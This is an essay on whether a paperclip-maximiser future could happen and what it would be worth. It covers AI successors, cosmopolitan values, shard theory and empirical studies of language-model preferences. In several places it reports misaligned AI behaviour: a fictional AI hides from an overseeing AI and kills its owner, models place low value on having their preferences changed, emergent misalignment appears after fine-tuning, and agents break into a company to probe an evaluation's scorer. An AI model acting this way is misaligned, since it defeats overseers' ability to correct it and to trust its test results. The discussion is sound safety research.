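Other writers think we should see AIs as our descendants. In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarises what he takes to be the position of Robin Hanson and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning. On his reading, they accept that AIs will probably want different things from us, and that the future would be better by human standards if human wishes prevailed. But they don't think we should do whatever it takes to ensure this, or keep AIs as servants for ever, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way in their place.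 Our own ancestors also gave way to people whose values they would sometimes have disliked, perhaps because they had no choice.

The comparison with ancestors is a good reply to anyone who rejects a future merely because its values differ from ours. A devout villager from the year 1300 who saw a modern city might conclude that history had gone badly wrong, yet few people now wish he could have prevented it. But he would also recognise much of what he saw, because parents still love their children, and people still mourn, joke and quarrel with their neighbours. We can be glad that our ancestors didn't fix every custom for ever and still worry about a successor with none of these things.

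Christiano objects to thinking of AIs as children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes him saying that it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. We could picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit as easily as we picture our automated children making strange art among the stars. He thinks neither comparison is accurate enough to settle whether we should welcome AI successors. He also warns that companies will soon be able to design machines to attract sympathy. An automated PepsiCo might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted that it deserved the galaxies would look like a monster.

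Daniel Faggella, another advocate of AI successors, wants humanity to aim for a worthy one, which implies that some would be unworthy. By Christiano's test, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the obedient AI is worth 1, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. Christiano thinks that some AIs with goals of their own would meet this demanding standard.

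His main reason is the golden rule. He would be reluctant to let the people of Earth ruin the people of another star for their own benefit, and an AI that we hadn't managed to align might be in a similar position to those aliens. He develops the idea with a scheme that he admits is crazy, in which we would simulate a planet until evolution produced intelligent creatures there, then show them the real world and let them run it. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would give up its own planet and receive another inside somebody else's simulation.

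Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. Christiano proposes studying the simulated creatures first and releasing them only if they would do the same for others. This would be extremely hard, because we would have to predict the choices of aliens whose societies we barely understood. They might also behave well only because they suspected a test. A paperclip maximiser would fail any reliable test, since it would never give up a planet it could turn into paperclips.

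Creatures who pass Christiano's test could have strange bodies, art and pleasures, but they must be willing to treat strangers fairly, so the test relies on a value that people already hold. He also separates whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we should be happy with what it would do. A conscious machine could deserve protection from cruelty and still be a terrible ruler. Even if he were fairly sure that an AI was a good successor, he would prefer an AI that left the decision to people, because they could still hand over the universe later.

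### What a cosmopolitan would call pointless

Cosmopolitan value is value that we can recognise in beings and cultures very unlike our own. A cosmopolitan might suspect that our distaste for paperclips is only a wider form of prejudice against foreigners. Yudkowsky answers by using "paperclips" to mean anything that would seem pointless even from a cosmopolitan point of view. If an alien's metal loops were poems or toys, or helped it remember its dead, they wouldn't be paperclips in this sense. We can't tell from the definition alone which alien projects are pointless, and people could apply it too quickly. But rejecting paperclips in this sense isn't prejudice, because someone who does so has already looked for something to sympathise with and found nothing.

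Nate Soares adds that this broad sympathy is itself a human value. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he would be thrilled to have AIs that cared, as we do, about sentient beings everywhere and about their "weird alien desires", but doesn't think we are on track for them. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he even expects the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien, so the accusation that he wants a future full of people like himself doesn't fit his view. He claims that a mind that welcomes strangers is unlikely to appear unless somebody manages to build one.

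Christiano disputes that a little kindness from AIs is so unlikely. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want even when those creatures can do nothing for them, and he sees no strong argument that AIs would care even less. Even slight concern could leave humanity with a great deal. If an AI controlled 10¹⁷ stars and gave humanity a trillionth of them, people would have 100,000 stars. One reader asked why a slightly kind AI might not also be slightly spiteful. Christiano agreed that it might have other wishes that conflicted with ours, and said he was arguing only against the claim that it would be too indifferent to spare anyone.

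Soares doubts that humans are kind in quite this way. If he had five dollars to spend on the world's fish, he would rather help them grow into creatures that understood friendship than give them what they want now. Christiano replies that most people would try to help differently if they saw that their help was unwelcome. Their disagreement matters for any cosmopolitan, because respecting alien creatures could mean giving them what they ask for or what we think is best in life, and they may experience the second as conquest.

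Some writers doubt that human values should set the standard even for our own machines. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say it is far from obvious that we should align AIs with human preferences, and note that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), Bostrom's recent account of alignment doesn't restrict AIs to preserving parochial values. Forethought, a research organisation, considers the possibility that AIs pursuing whatever is really good might produce something that seems alien to us. It suggests a deal in which present values govern the space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

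The value of most of the universe would then depend on whether the machines were right about what is good. If people kept a sphere a tenth as wide as the reachable region, they would have only a thousandth of its volume. If the machines' idea of the greatest good turned out to be pointless, the other 99.9 per cent would be paperclips in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Whether being interesting is enough

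Another view is that the future only needs to be interesting to be good. The short story *The Last Paperclip* tries to make the best case that any superintelligence is "aligned by definition" if an interesting future is all we care about. An author's note adds that the story is not advice to build a paperclip maximiser.

The story begins in 2051, when a benevolent AI called D governs the solar system with nearly everyone's approval. Jonathan Galloway, a loner who lives inside a comet, wants something to hold his papers together. He orders a new AI to make paperclips but forgets the line of code that would have given it human values. The AI, called A, works out that D would destroy it. It uses Jonathan's simulated sweetheart to persuade him to leave the solar system, hides in her memory while D searches the ship, and kills both her and Jonathan once the ship is light years away.

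A then fights D across the galaxies and exterminates a trillion alien races. Its probes are about as intelligent as people. They explore, tell one another stories, and argue about the best design for a probe. When usable matter runs short, probes meet in pairs, and the one that has made more paperclips takes the other apart. At the end, two probes who are old friends compare their totals beside an evaporated black hole. The loser agrees to become paperclips, and the winner then keeps counting as it dismantles itself.

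One reader called the story beautiful, and another concluded that any AI working on the scale of galaxies would have to be more than boring. A third thought Yudkowsky meant that such a universe might make a good story for us but wouldn't interest anybody inside it, including a maximiser without emotions. The story avoids this problem by giving its probes friendship, joy and a secret pride in surviving. Without these, the last scene would show two machines comparing very long numbers, which few readers would find moving.

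One reader expected evolution to save the future. Once probes began dismantling each other, those that cared more about surviving than about paperclips would win, and new life would begin. Another answered that evolution often stalls. Probes that checked their copies for errors might never vary enough, and a few generations of rapid growth could use up a galaxy before selection had changed the probes much.

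In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, the reader Slimepriestess objected to the example, calling paperclips a kind of "anti-art", like bank statements. Slimepriestess expected a real alien mind to make things we could partly appreciate, as people who dislike death metal can still admire the skill in it. If each clip were unique and stood for a moment in its maker's life, the collection would even seem spiritual. This is plausible, but the clips would then be interesting because they meant something to somebody.

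Being interesting can't be enough to make a future good. The extermination of a trillion races is more exciting to read about than D's peaceful government, but most people who enjoyed the story would still choose to live under D.

### Counting the losses

A recent LessWrong essay divides what people call AI doom into seven outcomes and argues that some are far worse than others. The writer considers the murder of humanity by machines an atrocity in every case, but thinks a universe settled by curious, social minds that had learned from human culture might still be worth 70 per cent of what we could have made of it. The writer assigns no value to a universe settled by a paperclip maximiser.

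The essay illustrates the difference with two buttons. The first represents a thirty-year pause in AI research, and carries a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 per cent of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second represents going ahead, and carries a 10 per cent chance that a successor species kills everyone and settles the universe. The writer would press the second button, but would press the first if the risk came from paperclip maximisers instead.

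The numbers support only part of this. Suppose that the future goes equally well whenever disaster doesn't strike, and that the survivors of a nuclear war can achieve almost nothing compared with what humanity lost. The pause then reduces the future's expected value by 15 per cent. Going ahead reduces it by 3 per cent if the killers are worthy successors (10 per cent of 30 per cent) and by 10 per cent if they are paperclip maximisers. On these figures, going ahead has the higher expected value even if the killers are paperclip maximisers. To prefer the pause in that case, the writer needs another reason, such as the harm a maximiser would do to alien civilisations.

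The essay then estimates how likely real AI successors are to be worth having, using Yudkowsky's standard that a good future contains conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. The writer gives an 80 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, 90 per cent that there would be more than one of them, and 99 per cent that they would care about each other. The writer also gives a 90 per cent chance that they would get bored with repetition, 80 per cent that they would pursue real achievements instead of hacking their own rewards, and 90 per cent that they would keep learning. The product is about 46 per cent, which the writer lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. The calculation leaves out a seventh quality, the feeling of making one's own choices, which the writer puts at 50 per cent but doesn't consider essential. Treating it as essential would halve the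 46 per cent to 23 per cent.

The writer also multiplies the chances that each of the six qualities is missing and gets about 4 in 10 million, which the essay presents as the chance of a classic paperclip future in which nothing of value survives. Commenters found two mistakes in this calculation. One is that it treats the six qualities as independent, although a single flaw in how people train AIs could remove several at once. If all the failures tended to happen together, the chance of losing everything could be as high as 1 per cent, or 25,000 times the essay's figure.

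The other mistake is about what counts as a loss. If Yudkowsky is right that the absence of one crucial value can ruin a future, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one quality is missing, which is about 54 per cent on the writer's own figures. A maximiser could also pass much of the test while wanting only paperclips. As one commenter pointed out, it could be self-aware, coordinate its many parts, avoid useless loops, learn constantly and insist on real paperclips.

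### How agents treat one another

All these tests judge a future by what it contains. Carlsmith argues that this leaves out half of what people fear about the paperclip maximiser. They fear that it will fill the universe with worthless things, but also that it will kill everyone and steal what belongs to them. Stories about AI usually combine the two, but they are different wrongs, and Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to separate them.

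A group of people in an ordinary liberal society might love paperclips. They might be kind, honest and law-abiding, and spend their own money on making clips to stack in their garages. Most of us would think this odd, but we would let them do it, just as we let neighbours collect stamps or play noise music, because we leave people free to waste what is theirs. A total utilitarian can find this hard to accept, because a garage full of clips could always contain something that produced more happiness. Taken to its end, the same reasoning implies that we should turn human bodies into a more efficient source of pleasure.

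Carlsmith concludes that people differ from the maximiser in more than how they want matter to be used. Decent people also give some weight to what others want, simply because others want it. When Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer that belonged to aliens with cruel farms, Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't just slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith thinks that if he himself woke up among peaceful paperclippers, he should probably leave them alone, even though he could put their factories to better use.

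This gives us a reply to Alphaceph's goddess that doesn't depend on the final arrangement of matter. Two universes could end with the same clips in the same places, one because a machine killed everyone and the other because generations of free people chose to make them. Anyone who cares how people treat each other can distinguish these universes, even though the goddess of order can't.

Carlsmith then imagines that the paperclip lovers work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, break no laws, and gradually come to own most of what humanity can reach. Other people keep safe and generous territories, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, whereas the usual paperclip story resembles an invasion. We may use force against invaders that would be wrong to use against a rival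 who settles faster.

The distinction is only as clear as the boundaries it relies on. A reader called tailcalled pointed out that parents cross their children's boundaries when they choose their meals, send them to school or have them vaccinated. We permit these things and forbid abuse because of the harm abuse does, so we need an account of what is good for a child as well as the idea of a boundary. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took no firm position, listed reasons some people expect boundaries not to last. Tiny machines that ignored boundaries might be much easier to build than defences against them. Cooperation might also stop being rewarded, because an AI can copy itself, whereas a person has to treat others well to gain allies.

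Carlsmith accepts that respect for boundaries isn't neutral between all values and isn't enough by itself. A society could hold fair elections, protect property and punish every theft while love, beauty and even consciousness slowly disappeared. Somebody with enough power also has to care about those things. He therefore treats respect for boundaries as a requirement in addition to sentience and kindness.

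### What we would owe a maximiser that feels

Suppose engineers discover a paperclip maximiser while it is still weak, and it is conscious and suffers when it has no steel. Its suffering would matter, like anyone else's. Carlsmith would go further and give some weight to what it wants, which means not tormenting it and helping it when we would give up little by doing so. He is even open to treating an unconscious agent this way if it is sophisticated enough. If aliens inspected our brains and decided that we lacked what they meant by consciousness, we would still want them to respect us. That is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than pain, because if nothing can go well or badly for a machine, it is hard to say how we could harm it.

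A little help would never satisfy the maximiser. Its wants grow with the number of paperclips it could still make, so a rule that tried to satisfy as many wants as possible might give it everything. Counting each mind equally wouldn't solve this, since it could copy itself. In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Tamsin Leake suggested giving it some paperclips, but fewer than it could get by murdering or manipulating people, because those aren't fair ways to divide the future. She would treat a human dictator's wishes the same way. This seems about right, though people would still have to decide how much a fair share is.

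Whether the machine should also have political power is a harder question. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition includes every human being but no AIs. Carlsmith suspects that if thinking, feeling AIs already share the world with us when somebody runs such a procedure, it should include them too. Excluding them merely because they aren't human would be speciesist, and if having different values from ours were grounds for exclusion, many people could be excluded as well. In 2008, at least, Yudkowsky advised against creating such minds until we are much better prepared.

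Wei Dai, another commenter on *Being nicer than Clippy*, preferred to wait before sharing the universe. Our descendants might study ethics for millions of years, discover what is right, and find that we had already given most of the universe away. If we waited, they could still share it later. Carlsmith replied that a team of programmers could use the same argument to keep all power from the rest of humanity until they had finished thinking. Dai answered that the programmers would be taking power from people who already had it, and that small groups trying to work out morality alone have a poor record, whereas humanity as a whole has made some progress.

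These differences justify caution about giving irrevocable control to a new kind of mind, but they don't justify denying it every benefit in the meantime. People could give a captive maximiser that hurt nobody a warehouse, a supply of wire and protection from cruelty, while refusing to give it the galaxies. If it tried to kill them for their atoms, they could stop it by force, just as they could stop a human attacker whose feelings also mattered.

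## What goals trained AI systems acquire

Whatever goals today's leading AIs have come from training, whereas the programmers in Bostrom's story design their AI's goal system. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers run a program that adjusts the numbers until the network predicts human writing well, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. They can describe the values they want it to have, but they can't write those values directly into the network. Whether such a system could turn out like the paperclip maximiser depends on the goals it acquires in training, which might be arbitrary, close to human values, or a mixture of the two.

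### The analogy with evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will leave AIs with strange preferences, much as natural selection left people wanting things that do nothing for their genes. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson paraphrases their core argument, which is that knowing natural selection or training produced a mind does little to help predict what it will want in other conditions. On this argument, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream and sucralose, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails.

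On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the invention of Oreos and Doritos turned a small gap between what people pursued and what natural selection favoured into a large one. Similarly, he thinks the helpfulness of present AIs probably won't carry over to the future.

The argument depends on two claims. First, many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training, so training can't distinguish between them. A chatbot that gives good answers might want its users to do well, or it might want high ratings. Second, a more powerful machine will have options it never had in training. If it could build its own raters, a chatbot that wanted high ratings would have reason to build billions that approve of everything, while one that wanted its users to do well would have no reason to build any.

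Critics have attacked the analogy itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the familiar objection that evolution has no goals. A defender can reply that reproductive success is comparable to a loss function, the score that training is designed to lower. The essay's stronger objection is that researchers can now observe how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than an analogy with animals. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables where readers would expect evidence.

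Natural selection also had no supervisor. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch each generation and refuse to breed from the ones that bite, and AI developers can test a model and retrain it. This makes a large divergence less likely than the story about snack food suggests. But a breeder sees only how dogs behave in a kennel or a house, and developers can't observe how a model would behave with powers it doesn't yet have.

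### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different comparison in 2022. The podcast AXRP (2023) described their approach, shard theory, as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the training is a person's own life, a love of ice cream is no longer puzzling, because a child who eats ice cream and finds it rewarding learns to want something that the training rewarded. One essay in the series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) argues that evolution is a bad analogy for advanced AI.

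*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, explains the mechanism with an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it.

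Yudkowsky's shards of desire are the drives that evolution left in everyone. In Pope and Turner's shard theory, each person acquires values from infancy onwards rather than inheriting them genetically. A taste for sugar would be a shard in Yudkowsky's sense. A shard in Pope and Turner's sense would be something like the pull a particular person feels when walking past a bakery after years of buying cakes there. Someone who had never seen a bakery would lack that shard but could still like sugar.

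If, as shard theory holds, values depend on which actions earn rewards in which situations, developers might be able to produce the values they want by controlling the rewards and situations. *What is shard theory?* describes learning how to do this as one of the programme's aims. It presents humans as the only known minds that are at least somewhat aligned, and therefore as the ones to study.

Shard theory probably gives too little weight to inheritance in humans, since twin studies suggest that genes explain part of the variation in human biases. It may also tie learning too closely to particular situations. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who reads a persuasive book about farming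 may immediately stop eating meat at all restaurants, without a separate reward at each.

A language model also lacks a reward centre that responds to smiles. Its developers have to supply a substitute, such as a rater's approval, and the model could learn to seek the approval itself. So even if Pope and Turner are right about how values form, developers could produce the wrong values.

### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

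Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

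They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

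The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models were also less likely to choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

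A paperclip maximiser would pass these tests perfectly, so coherence doesn't show whether a model's values are good. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which would reassure most people. Less reassuringly, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed, as Bostrom's argument about goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

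More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies built them. There would be no reason to expect this if training left each model with its own random goal. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping training data, most of which people wrote. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that evolution gave people all over the world the same taste for sugar, so a shared preference can still be a strange by-product of training.

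One of the team's experiments supports the hope that developers can shape values. The researchers used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with six members voting on each question, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can change a model's answers to questions it did not train on, although the votes came from simulated citizens rather than real people.

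Mazeika and colleagues say that their main method measures stated preferences. A model that picks one of two described outcomes doesn't bring that outcome about, and it may never act on the preference elsewhere. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of a final goal, which would have to guide what the system did in many situations where it could act.

### How the question changes the answer

The finding that drew most criticism concerned human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

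U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this exchange rate.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some over others. They suspected that the forced choice had created the preference. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. In other tests on five leading models, they reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries.

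The neutral answers don't entirely rule out the exchange rates. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than fitting exchange rates, so they didn't establish whether GPT-4o would still trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Developers also train chatbots to give fair-sounding answers, and a model could say that all lives are equal while favouring some in its other choices, as people sometimes do. Still, the experiment shows that nobody should treat the forced choices as the model's real values and dismiss the neutral answers.

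*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that allowing neutral answers also affects how well a model's stated values match its choices in concrete scenarios. Across 24 models, allowing them on the abstract questions removed weak preferences and made the match much closer. When the scenarios allowed them too, many models kept choosing "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below.

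The task a chatbot is doing can affect its choices as much as the answer format does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, both as bare questions and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context.

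They also repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same when the task changed, but the typical exchange rate moved by a factor of 2.47. Exchange rates are so fragile partly because the formula uses a logarithm. When a is 1, a shift of only 0.9 in the gap between two values of b multiplies the rate by 2.47. A model's preference for saving a child over receiving a kayak is therefore much better established than any rate at which it would trade some lives for others.

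In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence more directly. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then compared each set of seven versions with 30 alternatives, which gave 3,000 sequences per model. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as a worse one. A sequence passed only if this held for every pair of versions.

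| OpenAI model | Sequences that passed, reasoning off | Sequences that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the results conflict with the claim that coherence grows with scale, because the medium-sized model did better than the largest. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the pass rate for all three models. As Ajayi and colleagues point out, philosophers have long argued that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and the harder question is whether that function predicts new choices.

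*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows how little a fit to one question proves. When a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), it gives each option i a raw score v(i) and chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(v(i)) / Σ exp(v(j))

where the sum runs over all the options. Economists have used exactly this formula since the 1970s to describe a person who maximises utility with some random error. Any language model fits it on any single question, even if the scores are nonsense. The scores tell us about values only if they stay consistent from one question to the next. The study found the models coherent about the economic content of their choices, which it distinguished from whether economically irrelevant features left those choices unchanged.

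### Values in ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied how the company's Claude models behave in ordinary use. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. Another Claude model then listed the values in each reply, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence it. For instance, if a user complained about their job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency".

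The analysis found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations) and professionalism (22.9 per cent), followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Many others, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent, mostly when users made harmful or unethical requests. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and some of them led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards.

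These are familiar human values, and the pattern is roughly what Anthropic was training for. It also matches shard theory's prediction that different influences become active in different situations. But the method would have difficulty detecting an alien value, because it gives everything a short English label. If some replies reflected a preference for a certain syllable rhythm, the model labelling them might well record the value as "clarity".

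A paperclip maximiser that still needed people's approval would also be helpful, professional and thorough. Nothing in the conversations suggests that Claude is like this, and a hidden plan is a much more complicated explanation than successful training. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one can't fully determine Claude's underlying values from conversations alone.

### Side effects of training

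Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on a broad range of questions, though unevenly. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on unsafe computer code might start giving cruel advice about marriage. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning changed the network's responses to the training examples and the test questions in similar ways.

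This is a problem for anyone who hopes to shape values one at a time, because changing one habit can alter many others. It is also some evidence against the idea that training leaves unrelated fragments, since the bad habits seem to be connected and good ones may be too. However, the test questions can detect only misbehaviour that people would recognise, so they would probably miss a preference for molecular squiggles.

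Training might also lead a system to seek high scores for their own sake. After earning them in thousands of exercises, it could come to seek them, or information about how to get them, whenever it meets something that looks like a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

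A mixture therefore seems more likely than either an arbitrary goal or a faithful copy of human values. Present models have learned a great deal about what people care about, along with preferences that nobody intended. None of them is a singleton, and their developers can still retrain or withdraw them, so the experiments provide only limited evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which concerns far more powerful machines. Similarly, a scientist who had offered early humans only fruit, nuts and meat would have concluded that they liked nutritious food, without discovering that they would also like sucralose, which has no nutritional value.

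The lack of a decisive test is also no evidence for the prediction that the strange preferences would win. If a system with mostly human values and some interest in its scores became powerful enough to set the scores itself, the outcome would depend on how it weighed the two. It might ignore the opportunity, just as many people who could spend their lives on drugs choose not to. If it cared about the scores more than anything else and always wanted more, it could fill the galaxies with machinery for recording perfect scores, which would be as pointless as paperclips.
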